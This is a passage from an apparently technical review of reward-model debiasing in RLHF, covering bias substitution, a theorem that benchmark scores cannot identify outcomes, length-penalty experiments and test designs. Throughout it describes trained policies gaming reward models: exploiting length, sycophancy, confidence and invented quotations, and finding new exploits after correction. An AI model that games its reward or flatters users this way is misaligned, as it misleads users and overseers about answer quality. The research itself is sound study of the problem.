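A small change in the average score can hide a much larger loss in one category. The combined edit lowered the average for the Allen Institute for AI's model by 1.9 points. If the six RewardBench 2 categories count equally and one of them accounted for the whole loss, accuracy in that category fell by 11.4 points. Skywork-Qwen-8B's average did not change, but it would also have stayed the same if safety had fallen by 10 points and the other five categories had each gained 2. Fein and colleagues' overall figures don't show whether either model had such a loss.

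A developer could apply the same test to each category, but the test is hard to pass when a category has few prompts. Suppose the original and corrected models disagree on 10% of prompts. With 157 prompts, the standard error of the change is about 2.5 points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would rule out a five-point loss only if the measured loss were below about 0.8 points. With 300 prompts, a measured loss of up to 2 points would pass. The margin should also depend on the category, since the spread of scores on a leaderboard does not determine how much loss in safety accuracy a developer can accept.

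## Do biases reappear when a model is trained against the corrected reward?

Most experiments so far scored a corrected reward model on answers that people or other models had already written. A policy trained against that reward model writes its own answers, which can differ from the benchmark's in the features that bias the reward. Lamparth and colleagues describe one failure at this stage, which they call bias substitution, where a developer corrects one bias and the trained policy then shifts along another without getting any better. They prove that this can happen without showing up in any benchmark score, but their experiments are weaker evidence that it does happen.

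### Possible outcomes of a correction

To classify a correction, a researcher trains two policies from the same starting model with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The classification depends on the average true quality of each policy's answers and the average level of each spurious feature the correction did not target.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features |
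|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | None moves |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one moves |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one moves |
| Overcorrection | Falls | None moves |
| No effect | Stays the same | None moves |

A harmful correction counts as substitution if another feature moves in either direction. For example, a length correction that lowers quality and makes the policy less sycophantic is substitution, even though no bias has replaced the old one. With real data, Lamparth and colleagues ignore changes within the margin of error. But a researcher who tracks enough features will usually find one that moves, so few harmful corrections will count as pure overcorrection.

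The labels also don't depend on whether the targeted bias fell. One simulation used the earlier reward with a squared length term. The length coefficient estimated on a set of short answers was negative, so subtracting it made the trained policy's answers longer. The other spurious feature rose by 0.21 standard deviations, but true quality rose by 0.14 because longer answers were better in this simulation, so the result counts as success with side effects. When the coefficient was estimated on answers of average length, the same reward model and starting policy gave substitution, and quality fell by 0.10.

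### How far the trained policy moves

A simple model shows how correcting one feature can move another. Suppose the starting policy's answers vary in length φ₁, sycophancy φ₂ and quality φ₃, which are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with sycophancy and σ₁₃ with quality, while sycophancy and quality are uncorrelated. The reward model's score is

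r = aφ₁ + bφ₂ + wφ₃

and the true reward is wφ₃ alone.

Let c stand for the coefficients (a, b, w) and Σ for the correlation matrix. Weighting the starting policy's answers by exp(r/β), as the RLHF objective does, gives a probability density proportional to

exp(−½ φᵀΣ⁻¹φ + cᵀφ/β)

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same correlations, but with its mean at Σc/β. The trained policy's averages are therefore

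- length: (a + ρb + σ₁₃w)/β
- sycophancy: (ρa + b)/β
- quality: (σ₁₃a + w)/β

Removing the length coefficient sets a to zero. Average sycophancy then changes by −ρa/β, and the true reward changes by −σ₁₃aw/β.

While the reward favoured long answers, training also increased whatever tended to accompany length in the starting policy's answers. If long answers were less sycophantic, the preference for length was holding sycophancy down, and the correction lets it rise. If long answers were more sycophantic, the correction lowers sycophancy as well. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from one bias to another. In this model, though, the reward for sycophancy stays at b, and the correction only removes the indirect effect of rewarding length.

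The invented example below uses a = b = w = 1, β = 1, ρ = −0.5 and σ₁₃ = 0.3. The averages are in standard deviations. The last column shows quality after the developer rescales each reward so that all four policies reach a KL divergence of 1.3 from the starting model.

| Coefficients removed | Length | Sycophancy | Quality | KL divergence | Quality at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
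| Length | −0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| Sycophancy | 1.3 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.61 |

Removing the length coefficient alone doubles average sycophancy and lowers quality, while removing both coefficients brings sycophancy to zero. The two corrections don't interfere at a fixed β, because the averages are linear in the coefficients. The interaction for length, for example, is 0.3 − (−0.2) − 1.3 + 0.8 = 0.

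At a fixed β, quality also falls from 1.3 to 1.0 when both coefficients are removed. Much of this loss occurs because the corrected scores are smaller, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model. At equal KL, removing both raises quality from 1.30 to 1.61, while removing length alone lowers it to 1.14. A developer who tested only the length correction might conclude that debiasing lowers quality, when the cause is the remaining bias.

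These are the best conditions for joint correction, because the developer has identified every bias and measured every coefficient exactly. If the reward has a third bias that the developer missed, removing the first two can raise or lower that third bias in the same way.

### Why benchmark scores cannot identify the outcome

These formulas use the correlations in the starting policy's answers. A benchmark's answers come from elsewhere and may have different correlations. Lamparth and colleagues use this difference to construct four cases that look identical on a benchmark but have different outcomes.

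The reward is φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, the true reward is φ₃, and the correction removes φ₁. The three features are uncorrelated in the benchmark's answers. The developer then trains four different starting policies on the corrected reward. With β = 1, and 0.25 as an example of the small positive correlation in the proof, the formulas give:

| Length–sycophancy correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in sycophancy | Change in quality | Outcome |
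|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The benchmark answers, their rewards before and after the correction, and their true quality are the same in every row. This proves the impossibility theorem: no score calculated only from a fixed set of benchmark answers can always distinguish the four outcomes, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer. The theorem covers ranking accuracy on RewardBench, the headline accuracy of RewardBench 2, RM-Bench's scores by style, and the correlation between reward and length.

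Sycophancy falls in both rows where it changes. But changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 would make it rise by the same amount without affecting quality. The theorem therefore still holds under a stricter definition that counts only increases in another bias.

The theorem shows that benchmark scores can fail, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and then optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the policies' results was 0.75 with best-of-N and 0.61 with reinforcement learning, so benchmark accuracy was a useful but far from perfect guide. They also cite a study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score of four produced the weakest policy. However, the policies' average scores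 differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

The proof also requires the benchmark's answers to come from a source other than the starting policy. If they come from the starting policy and the developer knows β, the developer can estimate the trained policy's averages by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces.

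A companion theorem states that the average true quality and the average of every listed spurious feature, under both trained policies, are always enough to identify the outcome. This is true almost by definition, because those averages define the outcomes. The theorem is still useful as a list of what to measure, but researchers have only imperfect measures of true quality, and their lists of spurious features may be incomplete. Tests such as length-controlled AlpacaEval score a trained policy's own answers, but they don't report how its other biases changed.

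### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The reward was

r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100

where r came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and trained every policy for 600 steps on general prompts.

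To measure confidence, they had the policy give its best guess on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, along with a probability that each guess was right. Another language model graded the guesses. The AUC in the table measures how well these probabilities separate right guesses from wrong ones. To measure sycophancy, they questioned the policy's correct answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

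| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
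| AUC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

At λ = 8, answers were shorter, but the policy got many more trivia questions wrong and became slightly more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm. MMLU accuracy stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice questions would have missed the harm.

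Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length as the bias. They attribute it to reward models favouring confident answers and to a length penalty discouraging hedging, which takes up space. But the policy became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from the lower accuracy.

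The experiment also didn't test the proposed mechanism. The researchers did not check whether the reward model scored the policy's more confident answers higher than other answers of the same length, or whether the policy refused more questions. They can't say why accuracy fell. Missing reasoning steps are not an obvious explanation, because a guess and a probability take only a few words. Phrasing is also an unlikely explanation, because a language model graded the answers. The wide interval at λ = 8 suggests the drop in accuracy varied greatly between seeds.

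Sycophancy showed no clear trend. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which left limited room for an increase. The link between length and sycophancy in real answers is also weak, so the formula −ρa/β predicts little change. In an earlier abstract for ICML 2026, Lamparth and colleagues described a link between length and sycophancy that reversed when human and AI judges disagreed. The November 2026 version omits this claim.

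### Was the penalty too strong?

The penalty may have been much larger than the bias it was meant to correct. Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised verbose maths solutions, and among answers to the same general prompt, its reward's correlation with length was only 0.134.

If the rewards for one prompt's answers had a standard deviation of 5 points and their lengths one of 50 tokens (both guesses), a correlation of 0.134 would correspond to roughly 1.3 points per 100 tokens. The experiment's penalties of 4 and 8 points would then be about three and six times too large. For comparison, the average gap between good and bad answers was about 11 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B, a model from the same series.

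The answer lengths support the same conclusion. Training without a penalty made answers only 12 tokens longer than the starting model's. At λ = 4, answers were slightly shorter than the starting model's, and the losses in accuracy and calibration were not statistically clear. The losses became clear at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. However, the researchers cut off every answer at 256 tokens during training, which may have kept the unpenalised policy's answers from growing longer.

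The experiment shows that a strong length penalty can damage a policy in ways that don't show up in answer length or MMLU scores. It does not show that removing a measured length bias has the same effect, because the researchers did not include a run with λ set to the reward model's estimated length coefficient. Nobody outside the group seems to have repeated the experiment, and it covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

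Other work gives the idea some support. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Miao and colleagues, who trained three language models with a similar length penalty. The policies still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal. But the study showed this through examples and didn't measure whether the penalty had increased refusals. By contrast, Beigi and colleagues found that a policy trained to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy alone also showed more of the other. If the two biases rise together, correcting one should reduce both.

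A policy could exploit many other biases. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy audited Skywork-Llama-8B by rewriting answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tried, the reward model favoured 10 that a strong language model judged to be worse, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations from officials. They caution that a trained policy won't necessarily learn every bias in its reward model.

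### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested Fein and colleagues' removal of the length direction and Huang and colleagues' fitted length curve. They drew 64 answers to each prompt from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and had five reward models pick the best, before and after each correction. The prompts were 512 general ones from AlpacaEval and 807 school maths problems from GSM8K, none of which they had used to fit the corrections.

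The table shows results on the general prompts. The correlations are between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. The length-controlled win rates compare the answers picked by the corrected and original reward models, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Original correlation | Direction removed | Curve subtracted | Win rate, direction | Win rate, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
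| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Subtracting the curve almost removed the correlation pooled over all prompts, but it turned a mild preference for long answers into a preference for short ones in all three Skywork models. On maths problems, it instead left all five reward models with a preference for long answers, with correlations of up to 0.146. The curve probably reflects differences between prompts, which can have opposite effects on the two sets. For example, if harder maths problems get longer answers and lower rewards, the curve slopes down and subtracting it rewards length.

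Removing the length direction worked better. On general prompts, it brought the correlation closer to zero in all five reward models without reversing its sign, and improved the win rate in four of them. On maths, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the others by at most 0.2 points. Subtracting the curve lowered the AllenAI model's maths accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the others by at most 0.6 points.

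The comparison is not entirely neutral, because three of the researchers also developed the direction-removal method. That method learned its direction from long and short answers to the same prompt, while the curve came from rewards pooled over prompts. The results may therefore reflect the advantage of comparing answers within a prompt more than any difference between directions and curves. The researchers also used a single strength for the curve instead of tuning it for each reward model.

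The win rates are also hard to interpret. The AllenAI model slightly preferred short answers, and it did worse after either correction, even though removing the direction brought its length correlation almost to zero. That preference may have been useful, but the win rate's adjustment for length is also imperfect. In a study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, telling one model to write answers of different lengths moved its adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%, so differences of a few points could come from length alone. The re-tests also did not track sycophancy, confidence or any other bias, so a lower win rate could reflect either overcorrection or substitution.

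### What 30 published studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning to see whether existing methods avoid substitution. None of the papers reported enough to establish success by the survey's standard, which requires true quality to improve and the other listed biases to stay the same.

| Evidence on the trained or selected policy | Papers |
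|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but movement in other biases is largely unknown | 12 |
| The correction's effect on quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

For two of the five papers with evidence of harm, the evidence comes from the best-of-N re-tests. In a third, by Bu and colleagues, the policy trained with balanced data lost to the uncorrected policy more often than it won. In an earlier test of balanced data, by Singhal and colleagues, the reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Park and colleagues added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation, and in one setting the win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45%. They called the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

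The other 25 papers don't show that their methods failed, because most never tested for substitution. Only three measured another feature of the policy's answers, length in each case, and one of these also measured refusals. In that paper, the corrected reward model selected refusals of harmless prompts 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the uncorrected one. None of the 30 papers measured the policy's confidence, although a length correction could plausibly affect it.

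The CIRM neuron-editing study, which was not in the survey, found that a policy trained with a fixed length penalty gave shorter answers but used more exclamation marks. This is a case of one style feature increasing after a correction for another, though it comes from a single run.

### Correcting several biases at once

Correcting more biases leaves a policy with fewer to exploit. In the invented example, removing both the length and sycophancy coefficients prevented the rise in sycophancy caused by removing the length coefficient alone. Lamparth and colleagues still argue that a joint correction needs the same test as a single one. Setting several coefficients to zero on benchmark answers does not guarantee that they are zero on the trained policy's answers, because a nonlinear reward's coefficients depend on the answers used to estimate them.

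They therefore recommend measuring every targeted bias, and some untargeted ones, in the trained policy's answers. Even a good result would apply only to the biases measured. A developer who measured length, sycophancy and answer position could say that none of these had replaced another, but the policy might still have become more confident or more likely to refuse.

The neuron-editing study comes closest to testing this, since it trained policies on rewards corrected for five style features. But the joint correction barely changed answer length, so it was too weak to show whether a large reduction in one bias would increase another.

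*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a stronger attempt. The researchers first listed behaviours that a policy had used to exploit a reward model. They then built new preference pairs from answers the policy wrote during training. The winner in each pair showed none of the listed behaviours and had a reward in the top quarter, while the loser showed at least one. They retrained the reward model on these pairs and trained a policy against it. This policy still exploited the reward model, mostly in ways not on the original list.

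This is what one would expect if correcting known biases leaves unknown ones that the policy can exploit. The correction may still have been useful, because the new exploits could be less harmful than the old ones. It also may not have created them, since the original reward model may have had the same weaknesses, which the policy didn't exploit while easier ones were available.

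## How can several biases be reduced and the result tested?

A developer who uses one penalty per bias has to name every bias and tune a weight for each. Several newer methods act on many biases at once by changing the training pairs or the features from which the model computes its score. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* similarly treats verbosity, agreeable tone and sycophancy as one problem. The published experiments on these methods don't measure interference, but a fairly simple test could.

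### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues choose the benchmark result they want, then calculate which training pairs should count more or less. Their method, patterning, works as follows:

1. Train a reward model in the usual way.
2. Create many slightly different versions by continuing training with added noise, while keeping the parameters close to their original values.
3. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on each group of benchmark comparisons, such as RM-Bench's Hard comparisons.
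4. Compute the covariance between each pair's loss and each group's loss. If the versions that fit a pair better also do better on Hard comparisons, extra weight on that pair should raise Hard accuracy.
5. Find the smallest change in weights that should produce the desired change in every group, and retrain.

Step 5 accounts for overlap between the groups, but only to a linear approximation. The weight changes in the experiments were too large for that approximation to be reliable, so the researchers used it to choose the direction of the change and tuned the strength by trial and error.

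Their first version badly damaged accuracy on harmless requests. The second set a separate target for each category, with these changes in percentage points over five seeds:

| Category | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −2.0 | +4.5 | +12.1 |
| Code | −2.1 | −0.2 | +2.1 |
| Maths | −17.2 | −1.8 | +22.7 |
| Should refuse | −0.9 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Should answer | −1.7 | +1.0 | +9.8 |

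The large fall on Easy maths is probably the loss of a style bonus, since Normal accuracy barely changed.

RM-Bench varies both length and formatting, so patterning targets two biases, but the study doesn't report them separately. In the first version, the weights seem to have acted mostly on length. Their correlation with the number of bullet points was weak (−0.073) and disappeared among pairs of similar length (+0.005). The biases could be measured separately on RM-Bench, because its concise and detailed plain answers differ in length, while its detailed plain and Markdown answers differ mainly in formatting.

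Computing the covariances took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, but developers can reuse the weights on related models. Weights from Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2B model and 13.6 on the 27B model, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, which probably inflates the results.

### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. The developer adds ties to the training data and picks each winner at random. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove that this reduces reliance on spurious features in a simplified linear setting. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

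−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This is smallest at m = 0, so training discourages any feature that separates the two answers, even if nobody has named it.

Suppose the reward has coefficients a on length and b on sycophancy, and the two answers in a tie differ by d₁ in length and d₂ in sycophancy. Their rewards then differ by m = ad₁ + bd₂. The two biases can cancel in a single tie, but not across many ties in which d₁ and d₂ vary independently. If both differences have a mean square of 1, the average of m² is a² + b², which is zero only when both coefficients are zero. By contrast, a negative a that offsets a positive b can satisfy a correlation penalty on length. Ties lose this advantage if the longer answer is always more sycophantic in proportion to its extra length.

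Random labels weaken a bias without eliminating it. If the longer answer wins 70% of the original pairs and length is the only feature, the fitted coefficient is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Adding one randomly labelled tie per original pair lowers the longer answer's win rate to 60% and the coefficient to 0.41. Adding three lowers the coefficient to 0.20. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead labels its added pairs so that they cancel the original bias, but this requires an assumption that random labelling does not.

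Many ties have little effect because the model already scores the two answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the ties with the largest score differences. In one test, they trained Llama 3.2 1B to recommend hotels by direct preference optimisation. The right choice depended on price, distance, star rating and a random term. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, were correlated with better hotels in training and with worse ones in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a similar task with misleading emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

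The hotel task targets seven spurious features at once, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether each correction worked. The ties were easy to make because a program could copy the seven fields from another hotel. With ordinary answers, someone has to judge whether two are equally good. A reply under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the original study, acknowledges that ties cannot improve a model beyond that judgement. If the judge mistakes confidence for correctness, the ties will contain the same mistake.

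### Varying quality instead of style

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) present a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. Crome labels the better version in each new pair as preferred. It also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model should ignore their remaining differences in length and style.

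The table compares reward models built on Gemma 2 9B, in percent. RRM is an earlier method that also adds pairs with mismatched prompts.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

Crome has the highest mean but scores 3.3 points below RRM on Chat-Hard.

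The researchers also tested the models on 23 kinds of change that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text. A version of Crome that reads both answers together beat RRM on 21 of them. Most of this lead came from Crome's higher starting accuracy, since the changes reduced accuracy by similar amounts, 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM. Performance on these surface changes is also a poor measure of sycophancy.

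In best-of-N tests against ordinary training, Crome won 28% of comparisons and lost 14% at N = 4, and won 45% and lost 22% at N = 32. The margin grew because the GPT-4 judge declared fewer draws, while the ratio of wins to losses stayed at about two to one. On a safety test that covered both kinds of error, the answers Crome selected helped with fewer harmful requests than those selected after ordinary training, and refused harmless requests about as often.

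### Editing or restricting the model's features

*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits a finished reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's activations as a long list of features. Each layer has 131,072 features, of which only a few dozen are active at a time. The researchers compared 500 pairs of answers with identical wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and chose the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method sets these features to zero and converts the rest back into activations.

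Across six reward models, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points, while Easy accuracy fell by 5.1 and Normal by 1.0. Safety accuracy fell by 0.8. The researchers argue that sparse features are necessary, because subtracting the average activation difference between Markdown and plain answers cut overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%. But that edit subtracts the same vector from every answer, even those without formatting. Fein and colleagues' edit removes only the component present in each answer, and it lowered accuracy only slightly.

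SteerRM also reduced politeness bias. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0% on 200 pairs, and removing ten politeness features raised it to 66.0%. Like Li and colleagues' trap test, this test cannot detect overcorrection. The researchers did not remove formatting and politeness features together.

The features need checking on each model. When the researchers identified formatting features in a Skywork model and removed the same features from the Allen Institute's Tulu reward model, Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but Easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and Normal accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%.

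Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build sparsity into the training. Their score is

r(x, y) = Σₖ θₖ(x, y) gₖ

where θₖ is how strongly an answer shows factor k and gₖ is how much that factor counts across all answers. Neither can be negative, and training pulls most of them towards zero. The model is Bayesian because it learns a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a single value. The researchers expect sparsity to suppress spurious factors, but a length factor that predicts the labels well could survive.

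In a model built on Gemma 2B, the method cut the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons from 0.488 to 0.123. But Hard accuracy rose by 2.7 points, to 36.3%, while Easy accuracy rose by 6.5, to 82.9%. The gap widened from 43 to 47 points, so the model's reliance on style probably fell much less than the correlation did, if at all.

The method lengthened training of an 8B model only slightly, from 11.70 to 11.86 hours. Its effects on trained policies were uneven. For a policy trained from a version of Llama 3 8B, MMLU accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.5%, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 72.5% to 60.7%.

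### Which biases the experiments covered

| Method | Biases tested | Corrected together? |
|---|---|---|
| Patterning | Length and formatting | Yes |
| Selective ties | Seven hotel fields; emojis in another task | The seven fields only |
| Crome | 23 kinds of surface change | Yes, without naming them |
| SteerRM | Markdown and politeness | No |
| Bayesian non-negative model | Length and formatting | Yes, without naming them |

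None of these studies compared joint corrections with separate ones. With ties, a researcher could make one set of ties that varies only in length and another that varies only in sycophancy, then train on each set alone and on both together. Crome and the Bayesian model have no separate setting for each bias, but a researcher could still treat either method as a whole as one objective and a length penalty as the other.

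### A test for two biases

To detect interference, a researcher trains each of the four reward models with several random seeds, then computes the interaction for each bias, each category, and average accuracy.

This invented example has five seeds per model. The length gap is accuracy when the right answer is longer minus accuracy when the wrong answer is longer. The sycophancy gap is accuracy when the right answer agrees with the user minus accuracy when the wrong answer does. The last column is accuracy on harmless prompts that a chatbot should answer.

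| | Length gap | Sycophancy gap | Should-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 15 | 90 |
| Length only | 6 | 16 | 88 |
| Sycophancy only | 18 | 5 | 89 |
| Both | 9 | 7 | 82 |
| Interaction | +5 | +1 | −5 |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Standard error of the interaction | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.2 to 8.8 | −2.8 to 4.8 | −12.6 to 2.6 |

If the effects were additive, the joint model's length gap would be 6 + 18 − 20 = 4. The actual gap is 9, and the interval excludes zero, so the corrections interfere on length. The result for sycophancy is inconclusive.

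Should-answer accuracy also has a five-point interaction, but the results vary twice as much across seeds and the interval includes zero. The joint model is still clearly worse than the original on these prompts, by 8 points (interval 2.6 to 13.4). The developer knows that the combination lowered accuracy, but not whether the drop exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

An interaction needs more data than a single effect because it combines four uncertain averages instead of two. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per model, the standard errors are

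- single effect: s√(2/n)
- interaction: 2s/√n

Estimating the interaction between two debiasing objectives as precisely as the effect of one takes twice as many seeds per model and twice as many models, so four times as many runs. Detecting an interaction half as large as the single effect takes 16 times as many runs. If the standard deviation across seeds is s = 2 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point single effect takes about 7 seeds per model, or 14 runs. The same chance of detecting a 3-point interaction takes about 14 seeds per model, or 56 runs.

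An estimate of s from the uncorrected model may be inaccurate for the corrected one. In Wang and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy on Easy should-answer comparisons had a standard deviation of 1.1 points before the correction and 8.9 after it. Although both models used the same seeds, the standard error of the change in overall Hard accuracy was 1.2 points, about what independent runs would give.

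More seeds also can't reduce the uncertainty from a small test set, since every model answers the same prompts. To account for that uncertainty, the researcher can repeatedly resample the prompts, keeping all four models' results for each prompt together, and recompute the interaction each time.

### More than two biases

A full design trains a model for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of k corrections, or 32 models for five corrections. A half design needs only 16: one with all five corrections, ten with three, and five with one. These are enough to estimate every pairwise interaction, as long as individual and pairwise effects explain what happens when three or more corrections are combined. The half design doesn't include the uncorrected model, so adding it brings the total to 17.

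The half design uses its runs efficiently because all 16 models contribute to every estimate. A more obvious set of 16 would be the uncorrected model, the five with one correction and the ten with two. With one run per model, the standard error of a pairwise interaction would then be 2s, compared with s in the half design.

For five biases, leaving out one correction at a time takes only seven models, including the original and the fully corrected one. This shows what each correction adds to the other four, but not which pairs interfere. Adding five models with a single correction each brings the total to 12. The developer can then compare the effect of each correction alone with its effect when added to the other four.

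| Design | Models for 3 biases | Models for 5 biases | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 | 32 | Every interaction |
| Half | 4 | 16 | Every pairwise interaction for 5 biases; for 3, it confuses them with single effects |
| Single corrections and leave-one-out | 8 | 12 | Interference between each correction and the rest |
| Leave-one-out only | 5 | 7 | What each correction adds to the rest |

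The full design is best for three biases, because the half design is too small and the third row contains the same eight models as the full design.

### Floors, weights and policies

A category floor is the lowest accuracy a developer will accept in a category. The developer should set it before training, because seeing a good average first may tempt them to excuse a drop in accuracy in one category. The lower end of the confidence interval should be at or above the floor, not just the measured accuracy.

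Wang and colleagues' results show how floors would work. Suppose the developer allows a loss of at most five points in each RM-Bench category, measured on Normal comparisons, and in the RewardBench 2 average. The first version clearly fails on should-answer accuracy. The second passes in every RM-Bench category but narrowly fails on RewardBench 2. Its loss there was 4.3 points with a standard error of 0.5, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.4 points. Five points is also generous for safety, where a developer may want a stricter floor.

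The next step is to vary the penalty weights, because interference at one setting may disappear at another. Testing each of the two penalties at zero, half and full strength gives nine settings, including the original four models. The developer can then look for a setting that brings both biases within their limits and keeps every category above its floor. The final test should use different prompts from those used to choose the weights, since the best of nine noisy results will look better than it is.

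Finally, the developer should measure the biases in answers that the reward model selects or that a policy trained against it writes. Best-of-N selection takes less compute. The developer can draw 64 answers to each of 500 prompts once, then use each reward model to select from the same answers. A short reinforcement-learning run is a stronger test because the policy can learn to produce answers that were rare before training. In both tests, the developer should record true quality, the targeted biases, and off-target biases such as expressed confidence and refusals of harmless prompts.

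### What the test costs

If each training run takes about 9 GPU-hours, as Li and colleagues' length-debiasing run did, a test of two biases would cost roughly:

| Step | New training runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four reward models with five seeds each | 20 | 180 |
| Five more weight settings with one seed each | 5 | 45 |
| Best-of-64 on 500 prompts | 0 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning against the four rewards | 4 | 80 |

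The last two figures are rough guesses, and the final one assumes 20 GPU-hours per policy. Setting floors takes no computing time, though a small category may need more test prompts. For five biases, one seed would take about 145 GPU-hours with the half design and about 285 with the full design.

Edits to a finished reward model take much less compute to test because they need no retraining. Testing all 32 combinations of five edits requires only scoring. The researcher can repeat the edit with different sample pairs instead of changing the training seed. This matters when the samples are small. Only three of SteerRM's ten formatting features stayed the same when the sample was cut from 500 pairs to 50.

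When computing time is short, reinforcement learning is the first step to drop, as long as best-of-N remains. The weight sweep can also shrink to one extra joint setting. Testing on a smaller model saves time too, but is safer for finding large effects than for checking floors. For example, Patterning's second version raised Hard accuracy on all three sizes of Gemma 2, but the overall RM-Bench score fell by 1.0 point on the 2B model and rose by 1.7 and 2.1 points on the larger ones.

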